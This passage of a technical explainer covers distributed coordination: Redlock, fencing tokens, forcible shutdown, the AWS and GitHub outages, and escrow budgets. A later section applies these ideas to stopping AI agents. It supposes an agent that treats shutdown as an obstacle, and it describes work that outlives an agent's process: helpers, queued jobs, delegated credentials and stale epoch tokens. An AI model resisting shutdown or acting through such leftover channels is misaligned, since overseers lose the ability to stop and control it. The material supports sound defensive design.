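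Kleppmann's example of a pause was less successful. In it, X requests the lock and freezes while the replies are on their way. Every server's lock expires and Y obtains the lock. X then resumes, reads the old replies and proceeds as if it held the lock too. But antirez pointed out that X has to check the time after receiving the replies, so it would detect that the lock had expired. Antirez accepted that X could still freeze after this check and later act on an expired lock, but said that every lock with a time limit has this weakness.

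The dispute then depends on fencing tokens, which Kleppmann proposed as the remedy for that weakness. Redlock's random values have no order, so a resource can't compare two of them to find the newer one. antirez argued, for several reasons, that this didn't matter.

He argued that a resource that can refuse conflicting writes hardly needs a strong lock. This is largely right for a single record, where a version number would do. But a leader often changes many records over hours or days. With tokens, each resource only has to compare two numbers and needs no information about how the leader's changes fit together.

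He also proposed using the random value itself. A client writes its value into the resource before starting work, and the resource later accepts the client's change only if that value is still there. This protects a single update, but it doesn't keep a new leader in charge. Suppose A freezes just before writing its value, and C takes over and writes its own. When A resumes, it replaces C's value, and the resource accepts A's changes and refuses C's. With ordered tokens, the resource would have refused A's value because it was older than C's.

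He also argued that clients may reach the resource in a different order than they obtained the lock. This is true, which is why C has to register before it reads.

His last objection was that people often use locks where nothing can check a token, for instance when moving physical objects or calling another company's service. Kleppmann's remedy fails in those cases, but no other lock with a time limit is safe either. The objection shows a limit of tokens but doesn't make Redlock any safer.

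Kleppmann acknowledged "some good points" in the reply but kept his conclusions. He recommends a single Redis server if the lock only prevents duplicate work. If mistakes would be serious, he recommends a system such as ZooKeeper, which is built on a proper agreement protocol, and a token check on every access. ZooKeeper's transaction numbers can serve as the tokens. Kleppmann thought Redlock would probably fail a test by the Jepsen project, and antirez wanted to see one, but neither had results to cite.

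### Kubernetes' warning

A standard library for electing leaders may not include fencing, though developers can easily assume it does. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of computers, has a library that several copies of a program can use to choose one leader. Kubernetes' *leaderelection* (2024) warns that the library "does not guarantee that only one client is acting as a leader". The Go language's package index listed 1,279 other packages that import this library.

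The library uses a lease. By default, a leader steps down if it can't renew the lease for 10 seconds, while the others wait for 15 seconds after the last renewal they saw. The gap allows one clock to run up to about 1.5 times as fast as another. But a leader that freezes for 20 seconds may still send a pending request when it resumes. For planned handovers, one setting releases the lease as soon as the program starts to shut down. Kubernetes warns that two processes may then act at once unless the old leader has already finished its work.

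The lease record has a version number, so if two copies of a program try to claim the lease at the same time, only one succeeds. *Trying to understand Lease Lock*, a thread on the Kubernetes forum, explains this and confirms that two leaders can still exist briefly. The version number protects the lease record, but not a database elsewhere that both leaders can write to. Anyone who builds on the library has to add fencing tokens at that database.

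### The AWS outage of October 2025

A missing check at the point of writing caused a major outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025), the fault was in the software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service. A program called the Planner regularly produces a plan listing the servers that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in different locations and write the latest plan into DNS, the directory computers use to look up network addresses.

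On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow.

1. The slow Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, and it was.
2. While it worked through its list of DynamoDB's addresses, repeated delays held it up.
3. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them to every address.
4. The slow Enactor reached the main address for Northern Virginia and replaced the newer plan with its own old one.
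5. The fast Enactor started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. This removed the old plan that was now in use, so the main address led to no servers at all.

The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. New connections to DynamoDB in the region began failing at 11:48 p.m., and the last customers could connect again at 2:40 a.m.

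The slow Enactor failed in the same way as a leader that checks its lease and then freezes. Its check was correct at the time but out of date when it wrote. Checking again before writing each address would have shortened the gap between check and write without closing it. The reliable fix would be to store the current plan's number with each address and, in a single step, compare the numbers and replace the address only if the new plan's number is higher. The Enactors already made each replacement in a single transaction, so that two of them couldn't mix their plans, but as AWS describes it, they checked which plan was newer only once, at the start. Comparing the numbers inside the transaction would have blocked the old plan in step 4, and the clean-up would then have deleted a plan that nobody was using.

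That remedy is an inference from the account. AWS switched off this automation worldwide and promised to fix the fault and add further protection against incorrect plans before restarting it, but did not name the new checks. The incident also wasn't split-brain in the strict sense, because Amazon meant all three Enactors to work at once. A check would therefore need to compare the ages of plans rather than the epochs of leaders.

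The outage also exposed a weakness of leases. Another AWS system holds a lease on each physical server that runs customers' virtual machines. Renewing those leases required DynamoDB, so they slowly expired during the outage. Existing virtual machines kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on servers without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, there were so many leases to restore that attempts timed out before finishing and had to be queued again. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. All the leases were back at 5:28 a.m., three hours after DynamoDB's addresses were restored.

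### Epochs for coding agents

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* uses a task called W-311 to show how an epoch stops a late worker. Worker A loses contact, its lease expires, and the scheduler gives the task to worker B and raises the task's epoch. A has not been notified and is still running. When it finishes, it sends its change with the old epoch, and the receiving system refuses it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* places this check wherever a late change could do damage, including at the shared branch of the code, the record of completed work, and the program that carries out actions in the outside world. If one of these can't compare epochs, a gateway in front of it can. B's change has the current epoch, but it must still pass the usual tests and review. For a modest number of agents, one database that updates the epochs in transactions is enough, and according to the book, not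 every such system needs a group of voting servers.

W-311 is a worked example, so it doesn't show how often late workers occur. The book recommends replaying the sequence as a test whenever someone changes the scheduler. It cites the testing tool Sieve as a model. Sieve gave Kubernetes' control programs outdated or incomplete views of the system and found bugs in mature programs.

When the worker is an AI agent, ordinary software around the language model should attach the token to each request. It should use the number that A received with its task, and A should have no way to alter it. If the model writes the token itself, A might read in a status report that the task is now in epoch 8 and use that number. The resource would then accept a stale worker's change.

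Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, takes this approach in a working prototype for several agents that edit the same code. Agents don't change files directly. They send each request to a trusted program called a broker, which carries it out if the agent has permission. The prototype combines several protections:

- A registry gives only one writer at a time a lease on each working copy of the code.
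- A lock in the operating system prevents two control programs on the same machine from managing the same working copy, which could otherwise happen if each had its own registry.
- Every new lease comes with a higher fencing token, which the prototype attaches to the broker and to each operation, so a writer that has lost its lease fails the check even if it is still running.
- Before each change, the broker checks that the files are in the state it last recorded. This works like a version number and reveals changes that someone made without the broker.

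The operating-system lock could also protect against a failure that the token doesn't prevent. An ordinary file system doesn't compare tokens, so the broker has to check the token and then write, and it could freeze between the two steps. But a frozen process normally keeps its lock, so no second control program on that machine could take over in the meantime.

Nikolaev tested the prototype on six pairs of tasks from CooperBench, a set of programming problems for cooperating agents. A pair passed if both features worked after the software combined the two changes. In the static version, before starting work, an agent reserves everything it might edit. In the dynamic version, it reserves the parts it isn't sure it will edit only when it first tries to change them.

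| Method | Pairs passed | Pairs that had to run one after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel work without coordination | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Claim Plane, static | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| Claim Plane, dynamic | 3 of 6 | 3 |
| Always one after the other | 4 of 6 | 6 |

These results provide little evidence about fencing. The static version and the last method both ran every pair in sequence, yet one passed six pairs and the other four, so chance or differences in planning probably explain part of the spread in results. The test also ran all language model calls one at a time, and the paper reports no trial in which a replaced writer resumed and tried to change a file. Nikolaev presents the test only as a check that the mechanisms run, and warns against using six pairs to compare methods.

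The design's lease and lock work only on one machine, and a group of machines would need a shared store to issue the tokens. The broker also can't stop an agent that has another way to reach the files. The protection is strong if a coding tool lets the broker inspect each action beforehand. Otherwise, the system can only check changes after the agent makes them but before merging them.

### Cloudflare's single-instance objects

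Some cloud services build a similar check into their storage. Cloudflare's *Rules of Durable Objects* describes Durable Objects as small programs that each have a unique identity, run in one place and have their own permanent storage. An agent could run in one and keep its task and history in that storage. A third-party page, sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare Durable Objects*, lists running agents within Cloudflare's own AI systems as one of their uses.

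Cloudflare enforces uniqueness by checking that a copy is the current one when it starts handling a new event, such as a web request, and again whenever it accesses its storage. A network partition or a software update can cause Cloudflare to create a replacement while the old copy is still working on an earlier event. The old copy gets an error if it then accesses its storage, but if it finishes without doing so, it may never detect that it has been replaced.

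This protects the stored data, but an agent's most important work may happen outside that storage. Suppose an agent receives a request, waits three minutes for a language model's answer and then sends an email through an outside service. If a replacement started during the wait and handled a retry of the same request, the customer could get two emails, and neither copy would get an error. The agent could write "about to send" to its storage just before sending. An old copy would fail at that step, and a later replacement could find the note. But the agent could still freeze after writing the note and before sending the email.

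### Effects that no resource can check

An email can pass through a gateway that compares tokens. The gateway blocks A's message if C has registered there before the message arrives. But the gateway can also freeze, and if it freezes after approving A's message, it may send the message after C has taken over. A database receiving a write from the gateway can repeat the check, but a person receiving an email doesn't compare tokens.

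Suppose A tells a customer that a withdrawal has gone through, while C tells them that the bank has refused it. The customer may read A's message last and act on it. Adding the epoch to the text wouldn't help a customer who can't tell which epoch is current. C can send a correction, but it can't undo what the customer has already done. The same problem arises with a phone call or the movement of a robot arm. Reading can also have a lasting effect, because a file store can refuse A's next request but can't take back a confidential file it has already sent.

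Other companies' services may offer only partial protection. A bank's payment interface usually has no field for a customer's epoch numbers, but it may accept request keys. If A and C use the same key for withdrawal 51, the bank pays once. The agents have to derive the key from the withdrawal itself, because keys they made up separately would differ. Request keys also don't stop A from making a new payment that it decides on alone.

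A late or duplicate message often does little harm. When it would do harm, C has to know that A has stopped before C sends anything. A wait like Chubby's lock-delay makes it likely that A has stopped, and switching A off can make it certain, but neither can recall a message that A has already sent.

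## Forcible shutdown, and stopping an AI agent

Leases and fencing tokens both leave the old leader, A, running. With forcible shutdown, a device outside A cuts A's power, or its access to whatever it could damage, before C takes over. Engineers also call this STONITH ("shoot the other node in the head"), and cluster manuals usually call it fencing, although it doesn't involve tokens.

### From a suspicion to a fact

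Red Hat's *Configure Fencing*, a chapter in a manual for the cluster manager Pacemaker, starts from the familiar problem that an unresponsive node may still be using the data. The remedy is to make sure the node is off before another node touches that data. In the payments example, this takes five steps:

1. C, D and E stop receiving heartbeats from A.
2. They elect C by majority, so a cut-off minority can't shut down a leader that the majority still follows.
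3. C tells a power switch to turn A off.
4. C waits until the switch confirms that A has no power.
5. C reads the balance and starts handling withdrawals.

Suppose A checks its lease and then freezes with a payment order ready to send. Cutting A's power erases the order along with the rest of its memory, so A can't send it later. This requires no clock and no check at the database. But an order A has already sent can still arrive, so C may need fencing tokens as well.

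LINBIT's *2-node Pacemaker Clusters* describes a similar sequence for pairs of servers running DRBD, which copies each disk write to the partner server. When the partner stops responding, the surviving server suspends its reads and writes and bars the partner from becoming leader. The surviving server resumes once it has confirmed that the partner is shut down. The partner can lead again only after it has restarted and copied the changes it missed.

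A cluster may also shut down a node that still responds. If a service on that node fails to stop, starting the service elsewhere would leave two copies running, so the cluster turns off the whole node.

The procedure doesn't test whether the suspicion was correct, so A is shut down even if it was healthy. GitHub's *Recent Load Balancer Problems* describes several cases in which heavy load made heartbeat checks time out although the services were working. Pacemaker tried to move a service to another machine, but the command to stop it also timed out, so Pacemaker had the whole server powered off. If that server also ran the load balancer, the program that distributed GitHub's incoming traffic, the site went down. GitHub concluded that its protection was causing more downtime than it prevented. It made the checks less frequent and the timeouts longer, and reported no false alarms afterward.

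### Power cuts, access cuts and watchdogs

| Method | What happens to the old leader | How the successor knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | It loses power and everything in memory | The power device confirms it | The device needs its own power and network |
| Access cut | It keeps running but can't reach a disk or network | The disk or network switch confirms it | Any path that nobody blocked stays open |
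| Watchdog timer | It resets itself | Enough time has passed | The timer has to work, and the successor has to wait |

A power cut is the most thorough of the three, but it also stops every other service on the machine and destroys evidence of what went wrong. SUSE's *Configuring Node Fencing in a High Availability Cluster* describes a way to keep some of that evidence. Before cutting the power, the cluster checks whether the node has crashed and is saving a copy of its memory. If so, the cluster treats the node as shut down, because the node will restart once it has saved the copy.

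Cutting a node's access leaves it running so that an administrator can examine it. According to Red Hat's *Fencing*, the administrator should find and fix the fault and then restart the node, and some devices need a further command to restore its access. The cut protects only the path that the device blocks, so if the cluster blocks A's access to the payments database, A can still email customers.

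A watchdog is a timer inside the node that resets the machine when its countdown reaches zero. While the node is working properly, its software keeps restarting the countdown. SUSE describes two ways to use a watchdog. In one, nodes exchange messages through a shared disk, including orders to shut down, and the watchdog resets a node that is too faulty to shut down when ordered. In the other, the cluster has no shared disk and relies on the watchdog alone.

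Without a shared disk or a power switch, C gets no confirmation that A is off, so it has to work out how long to wait. Suppose A's countdown lasts five seconds, and A restarts it only after sending the other nodes a request and getting replies from a majority. If A freezes before restarting the countdown, the countdown resets A within five seconds of the request. At worst, A restarts it just before it runs out and runs for another five seconds. C can therefore take over once ten seconds, plus a small allowance for clock error, have passed since the voters last replied to A.

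This is similar to a lease, except that hardware enforces it, so if A freezes, it can't resume an hour later and send its payment order. The timer must be independent of A's software, because a timer simulated in software could freeze with everything else.

### When nobody can confirm the shutdown

Suppose C orders the shutdown and gets no reply. The power switch may have turned A off, never received the order, or failed. If C took over, it would again be treating silence as proof that A had stopped, which is the mistake the shutdown was supposed to prevent. C has to wait, even though this may leave customers without service.

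The wait can be long if the power device fails together with the node. Many servers have a small built-in controller that can turn the machine off remotely. If the controller shares the server's power supply, a power failure stops both. The other nodes then get no answer from either one, just as they would if a network fault had cut off both while A kept running. Red Hat warns that a cluster in this position can't recover and must stop all its services.

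Red Hat therefore says that shutdown devices must not rely on the cluster's own network, and that at least one device for each node must have a separate power supply. A device also should not need the node's help, since the node may be too faulty to respond. A program that logs in to the node and asks it to shut down is acceptable only for testing.

Pacemaker allows one minute for a shutdown by default. Repeated attempts with the same device share that minute, so if the first attempt uses all of it, Pacemaker does not try that device again. A different device gets its own time limit. SUSE recommends two or three devices for critical work.

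If every device fails, an administrator can follow LINBIT's instructions to check that the node is off and manually confirm this in Pacemaker. The services can then start, but if the administrator is wrong, the cluster has two leaders. Administrators can also disable forcible shutdown, but Red Hat strongly advises against this in real use because the cluster then treats failed nodes as safely off, whether or not they are.

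Even a device's confirmation can be wrong. Red Hat's manual reproduces a warning that one program for built-in controllers may report success before the node has lost power. A slow shutdown is also dangerous. GitHub's *A Note on the Recent Outages* (2010) describes a file server that stopped sending heartbeats under heavy load. Its partner was supposed to shut it down and take over, but the old server "was not killed quickly enough", and GitHub had to clean up a split-brain pair.

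### Two nodes that shoot each other

When a partition separates two healthy nodes, each may order the other's shutdown. If both orders get through before either takes effect, both nodes go down and the service stops.

In a larger group, voting first prevents this because only one side can have a majority. Pacemaker generally requires a majority before it shuts down a node on the other side. When a pair splits, neither node has a majority. The usual setting for pairs lets a surviving node carry on alone, so during a partition each node can order the other's shutdown.

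The remedy for pairs is to make each node wait a different length of time before ordering the other's shutdown. The difference between the waits must be longer than the power device takes to act. For example, if A waits 5 seconds and B waits 15, the device has ten seconds to turn B off before B can order A's shutdown. Random waits usually differ by enough, but not always, so LINBIT recommends fixed ones, with the shorter wait for the node that runs the most services. Waiting before any shutdown also gives a brief network fault time to pass.

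Nodes with unequal waits can still shut each other down in a loop. Suppose A turns B off, and B restarts while the link is still broken. B can't reach A, treats it as failed, and turns it off. A then restarts and does the same to B, and so on until someone repairs the link. To prevent this, a restarted node can be set not to start services until it has made contact with its partner. But if one machine is permanently lost and the other restarts, an administrator has to override the rule. LINBIT warns against doing so unless the administrator is certain that the missing node is down and won't return with newer data.

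### GitHub's outage of December 2012

GitHub's *Downtime last Saturday* (2012) describes what happened when many pairs of file servers lost contact at once. Each pair had one active server and one on standby. Pacemaker and related software detected failures, DRBD copied the active server's changes to the standby, and the standby had to shut down the active server before taking over.

On Saturday 22 December, engineers updated the software on central network switches, which also worked in pairs. The update caused problems, so the engineers disabled the links between half of these switches and the rest of the network while the manufacturer investigated. While collecting diagnostic information, the manufacturer stopped a program on one of the disconnected switches, which nobody expected to affect traffic.

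The other switch in the pair stopped receiving heartbeats, but its direct link to the first switch still appeared to be working. It therefore treated its partner as running but inconsistent, and fell back to working as a separate switch. The network then had to rebuild its connections, which for about a minute and a half blocked nearly all traffic between the switches that connected the servers. If the direct link had gone down, the second switch would have treated its partner as dead and taken over smoothly.

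GitHub had placed many file servers in different racks from their partners so that one fault would not stop both. These servers lost contact with each other for longer than their heartbeat timeouts. They ordered their partners to shut down and tried to take control of the files, but the broken network did not deliver some of the orders. When traffic resumed, both servers in a number of pairs were set to be active for the same files. They shut each other down, and many pairs had no server running.

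GitHub took the whole site offline and watched the network for about 30 minutes before starting repairs. In each pair, engineers had to restart the previously active server as the active one, because it had the newest files. Central logs usually showed which server had been active. When they didn't, engineers started one server without its file service and read the logs on its disk. The recovery took more than five hours, and the site reopened at 8:23 p.m.

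The shutdown orders failed because they depended on the same network whose failure had triggered them. GitHub acknowledged that its clusters' reliance on network equipment to communicate was a known problem, and said it was working with its hosting provider to fix it. It also decided to suspend automatic failover before making even minor changes to the switches.

GitHub does not mention any lost or corrupted files in its account. The mutual shutdowns may have protected the data, but they led to a long outage. Giving the two servers in each pair unequal delays could have kept one of them running once traffic resumed. Waiting two minutes before any shutdown would probably have prevented the whole episode.

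### What outlives a stopped agent

Unlike a cluster node, an AI agent trying to finish a task could treat a shutdown as an obstacle, which is a reason to stop it from outside rather than ask it to stop. The nearest equivalent to cutting a node's power is to end the process that calls the language model and carries out the actions it outputs.

Ending an agent's process prevents it from making new decisions, but work it has already started may continue. Suppose agent A schedules a bank payment for 5 p.m., queues a receipt to be sent, and gives a helper agent a credential for handling refunds. An engineer ends A's process at noon. The helper keeps working, the queue sends the receipt, and the bank makes the payment at 5 p.m.

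The built-in controls may not even stop the agent's own actions. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that stop and timeout controls in common agent frameworks are unreliable.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, compare the signs that an operator might take as proof that an agent has stopped:

| Sign | What it shows | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
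| A remote service confirms a cancellation | It accepted or attempted the cancellation | Work already under way finishes |
| The agent's process has ended | That program is no longer running | Helpers and queued jobs carry on |
| The issuer has revoked the agent's credential | That credential no longer works with the issuer | Credentials derived from it still work, and accepted jobs go ahead |
| One service has no work left | That service is clear | A message arrives from another service |

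The row about cancellation describes normal behaviour. In MCP and A2A, two common protocols that connect agents to tools and to other agents respectively, a cancellation is a request, and the receiver may be too far along to comply.

Similar gaps exist in the systems that carry an agent's messages. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines several, including Kafka and NATS. In Kafka, a request authorized before a revocation could still add data after all the servers in a fixed group had applied the revocation. NATS could report no stored or waiting messages while work it had already handed out could still publish new ones. Santos-Grueiro proposes a gate that blocks new uses of the revoked authority and reports success only after earlier work has finished.

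Stopping an agent can also trigger a new task. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) considers an agent that sends a regular signal, with a task set to run if the signal stops. An operator has to disable that task before ending the agent. If a service must stay available, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops. The paper proposes recording everything each agent starts, delegates or schedules, so that a shutdown program can find and cancel it. If the records are incomplete, the program may have to interrupt unrelated work too.

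*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends passing a parent agent's interruption on to its sub-agents, but the message may not arrive during a partition. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, which works more like a watchdog. A sub-agent's credential lapses unless its parent regularly proves that it is still running. This limits how long a sub-agent can act without its parent, if the scheme's assumptions about timing and keys hold. It would stop A's refund helper, but it wouldn't cancel the five o'clock payment that the bank has already accepted.

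### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang propose a way to establish that an agent's authority has ended. They call the original grant of authority a root. In the example, the root is the operator's permission for A to handle withdrawals. The payment, the receipt and the helper's credential all depend on it. Root-scoped quiescence means that this grant can no longer cause a new effect at any listed service, and that the operator has a record of the relevant effects those services accepted before the cut-off. Work that depends on other grants may continue.

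1. **Advance the epoch.** A permanent record retires epoch 7 of the grant and moves to epoch 8. From then on, nobody can create, pass on or enlarge authority under epoch 7. The same step fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent under the old epoch. It doesn't stop work that already has permission.
2. **Find the work that depends on the grant.** Each job and credential carries a record of the grant it uses. Suppose a helper works for both A and another agent, F. If F's grant is enough by itself, the helper can switch to it and continue the same work. If the helper needs both grants, it has to stop.
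3. **Install a barrier at every service.** Once the barrier is in place, the service refuses any action that relies on epoch 7, as with a fencing token. It also issues a receipt for each relevant action it accepted earlier. Each service uses the order in its own log to decide what came before the barrier, so the services don't need matching clocks.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Suppose a queue sends a payment request and then reports that it is empty. The bank, which hasn't received the request yet, reports that it has no work from A. Both reports are true, but the payment can still happen. Each message therefore has a unique identifier, and the record must show that the receiver accepted it, that a barrier refused it, or that it expired. For an accepted message, the receiving service also has to account for the work it caused.
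5. **Combine the reports.** A verifier returns "quiescent" only if every service has reported, every barrier is in place and every message has an outcome. It returns "not quiescent" if it finds live work or an action that a service wrongly accepted after its barrier. If evidence is missing or contradictory and it finds no such problem, it returns "indeterminate".

Neither a timeout nor an agent's own statement that it has stopped is enough to change "indeterminate" to "quiescent". A cluster follows the same rule when it waits because a power switch hasn't answered. Zhu and Wang justify the rule with the same kind of argument that applies to two cut-off nodes. If a service can neither list nor block its pending work, the available reports can be the same whether it has nothing left to do or still holds a delayed payment.

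The receipts would also help a successor. If the bank accepted withdrawal 51 before its barrier, C can find the receipt and avoid ordering the payment again. A receipt shows only that the bank accepted the order, so the money may not have arrived. The procedure also does not reverse a payment, recall an email or erase information that A has already read.

### What the test shows

Zhu and Wang tested a small version of the procedure in 17 cases, on one machine and without real payments or outside services. In the main comparison, a separate program scheduled an effect before anyone tried to stop it. The controller then sent a cancellation, which the program acknowledged, but it tried to carry out the effect anyway, much as a slow remote service might. The runs differed only in what else the controller did.

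| Measures besides the cancellation | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Accepted in both |
| New epoch, no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| New epoch and barrier | 2 | Refused in both |

As the case without a barrier shows, advancing the epoch isn't enough. The old authority keeps working until the service itself starts refusing it, as with fencing tokens.

In two further cases, the barrier still worked after the system reloaded its records from disk, and against a program that had opened the records before the epoch changed. The remaining cases covered the accounting rules. For example, the result was "indeterminate" when a service gave no evidence or a barrier was missing, and "not quiescent" when a job was still open or a message was in transit. In one case, shared work continued after being moved to another grant.

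All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified. They also wrote a separate checking program, which agreed with every result. To test the checker, they altered valid records in 44 ways that broke the rules and recalculated the digital fingerprints so that the changes wouldn't be obvious. The checker rejected all 44 altered versions.

These results support the claim that the software follows its own rules. They don't show how often late effects occur or whether a real bank or email provider could supply the evidence, and Zhu and Wang don't claim that they do. The broader guarantee comes from a mathematical proof whose assumptions would be hard to meet in practice. The list of services must be complete, every listed service must enforce its barrier, and every job must carry a correct record of the grant it uses. If A has an unlisted path to the bank, the verifier could report "quiescent" while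 A's payment is still on its way.

The procedure also favours safety over availability, since a service that never responds can keep the result at "indeterminate" forever. But a successor may not have to wait for every service. If the payments database has installed its barrier but the email provider can't, C could start handling withdrawals and leave customer emails to a person who can check what A has already sent.

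## Dividing authority in advance so that both sides may act

Votes, leases, fencing and forcible shutdown all leave one node in charge, so customers who can reach only the other side have to wait. Authority doesn't need a single holder if it consists of countable units, such as dollars to spend or calls to a paid service. Each node can receive a share while the two are still in contact, then use it during a partition without finding out whether the other is still running.

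Suppose a company allows agents A and C to spend $500 between them. If each keeps its own copy of the total and both copies show $500 left when the link fails, they can spend $1,000. If each agent instead gets a $250 share in advance, they can't spend more than $500 however long the partition lasts. But if A needs $300 and C needs nothing, A has to turn down a purchase within the company's limit while C's $250 goes unused.

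### Escrow and bounded counters

The idea comes from the escrow method, which O'Neil published in 1986 for databases in which many transactions change the same total, such as the number of items in stock. Ordinary locking makes each transaction wait until the one before it finishes. With escrow, a transaction sets aside the amount it may need, and others can use the rest without waiting. If a shop has 100 items and an unfinished order has set aside 30, other orders can take up to 70, whether or not the unfinished order goes through.

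*Conflict-free Replicated Data Types (CRDTs)* (2018), a survey of data structures whose copies can change separately and merge later, describes how to extend escrow to several copies of a database. In this design, called a bounded counter, each replica receives a number of allowed subtractions, and the total can't exceed what is available. In *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015), Balegas, Serra and colleagues built one on Riak, a database that can keep copies in several data centres.

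In the paper's example, a counter starts at 40 and must not fall below 10, so there are 30 rights, each allowing a replica to subtract 1. Replica 0 starts with all 30 and gives 10 to each of the other two replicas. Replica 1 later adds 1 to the counter, which creates one more right. After some subtractions, the remaining rights are as follows.

| Replica | Created | Given away | Received | Used | Left |
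|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The counter is now 40 + 1 − 11 = 30, which is 20 above the minimum, and the replicas have 20 rights left between them.

A replica can safely calculate its own rights from out-of-date records. Only the replica itself records the rights it has used or given away, so it always has the latest version of those numbers. It may not yet have received the record of rights that another replica sent it, in which case it underestimates what it has. Old information can therefore make a replica refuse a subtraction that the rule permits, but can't make it carry out one that the rule forbids. The recorded numbers never fall, so two replicas merge their records by keeping the larger number for each entry, and receiving the same record twice has no further effect.

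Transfers reduce the amount of idle money. While the link works, C can give A $150 of its share, which lets A make the $300 purchase. C deducts the $150 from its share before A receives the record of the transfer. If the link fails between these two steps, neither agent can spend that money until the link returns.

Each share still needs a single holder. If the coordinating program loses contact with A and restarts it on another machine with the same $250, both copies of A can spend it. Dividing the budget limits the damage to A's share, but the group must still fence off the old copy or confirm that it has shut down before giving that share to a new one.

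Bounded counters suit many kinds of limits. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) uses one for a health system's budget, which falls with each purchase and rises with each payment. *Stingray* (2025) uses one for cryptocurrency accounts, so that payments don't need a full agreement protocol.

### Rules that survive a merge

Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) worked out in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* when nodes can safely make changes without contacting each other. Their test uses invariants, which are rules the data must obey at all times. Suppose two nodes start from the same data, which obey an invariant. Each makes changes that keep its own copy valid, and then they merge their copies. If the merged data always obey the invariant, the changes are invariant confluent with respect to it.

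| Rule | Change | Invariant confluent? |
|---|---|---|
| The balance stays above a minimum | Add money | Yes |
| The balance stays above a minimum | Subtract money | No |
| No two records have the same number | Add a record with a particular number | No |
| No two records have the same number | Add a record with any unused number | Yes |
| Every employee's department exists | Add an employee | Yes |
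| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department | No |

Bailis and colleagues proved that this condition is sufficient and necessary. If the changes are confluent, each node can check the rule on its own copy and proceed without waiting for the other. If they aren't, there are two sets of changes that are valid separately but break the rule when merged. During a partition, the nodes must wait for each other, refuse changes that look valid, or risk breaking the rule.

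Spending from a shared limit fails this test, but escrow passes it by giving each agent its own limit. A and C each check that their own spending is at most $250, rather than that total spending is at most $500. Only the agent itself can change its spending, so a merge can't break either limit. If both agents stay within their limits, the total is at most $500.

The method enforces only the rules that someone has written down. In the payments example, a rule against negative balances would not have caught the double payment. Catching it would have required a rule that limited the payments themselves.

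Even a demanding application may need coordination for only a few changes. Bailis and colleagues examined TPC-C, a standard database test that imitates a wholesale supplier. Ten of its 12 rules allowed servers to make changes separately. The other two required order numbers to be consecutive. Their prototype gave each order a temporary number and coordinated only to assign the final one, which a single server could do. It handled 12.7 million orders per second on 200 servers, about 25 times the best earlier result.

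### A refund that pays for a third action

Subtracting a number in a database and paying a supplier are separate steps, and a system can fail after one and before the other. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which every share is correct but the agents still exceed their limit. A user authorizes two paid actions, and a controller (the program that hands out the work) assigns one to worker A and one to worker B.

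| Event | Actions charged to the budget | Actions that have happened |
|---|---|---|
| B makes its payment | 1 | 1 |
| A sends a payment request, and the reply is lost | 2 | 1 |
| The controller times out and refunds A's action | 1 | 1 |
| B spends the refunded action | 2 | 2 |
| A's original payment completes | 2 | 3 |

A longer timeout doesn't solve this. The refund is safe only if the request was lost, and however long the controller waits, it can't tell a lost request from a delayed one. A node likewise can't tell a dead leader from one it can't reach.

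The action therefore has to keep counting against the authorized limit until there is evidence of what happened to it. B then can't make another payment, so if A's payment completes late, the total is two. If A's request never arrived, the user gets one action fewer than they authorized until someone can confirm that it didn't arrive. Request keys can't prevent an extra payment by B, because it would have a different key from A's payment.

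### Zhu and Wang's budget protocol

In Zhu and Wang's protocol, every unit of the budget is always in exactly one of six states, so the amounts in those states add up to the original grant.

| State | Meaning | How the unit can become available again |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Its holder may spend it | It already is |
| In transit | One worker has sent it to another | The receiver accepts it, or the system cancels the transfer |
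| Reserved | A worker has set it aside for an action | Records prove that the action never left and never will |
| Uncertain | The request may have gone out | Evidence shows that the action didn't use it and no longer can |
| Spent | A receipt confirms the charge | It can't |
| Written off | An administrator has given up on learning the outcome | It can't |

Each action has to pass through a gateway, a trusted program between the agents and the outside world.

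1. The worker's software reserves the most that the action could cost. It records the exact action, the recipient, the epoch and a request key.
2. Before sending anything, it changes the reservation to "uncertain" and signs a permit for the action.
3. The gateway checks the permit and refuses requests from an old epoch. If it has already accepted the same request, it returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action.
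4. A signed receipt changes the actual cost to "spent" and releases the remainder.
5. If there is no receipt, the software asks the gateway. It gets the whole reservation back only if the gateway certifies that it never accepted the request and has raised the epoch so that it never will.

The software records a request (step 2) before sending it (step 3) in case the machine crashes between the two. After such a crash, the budget lists the action as uncertain even though it was never sent, so some money may stay blocked. In the reverse order, a crash could leave a real payment that the budget doesn't include.

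Similarly, while a transfer between workers is in transit, neither worker can spend the money. One permanent record determines whether the receiver has accepted the transfer or the system has cancelled it, and a timeout alone can't determine this.

Agents can also count the same budget twice when they combine their results. Suppose two workers each report to a reviewer that $100 is left. If both mean the same $100, the reviewer must not add the amounts. The protocol merges budgets only if they have no units in common, and it removes the old budgets when it creates the new one. A reviewer that only reads the workers' results gains no budget.

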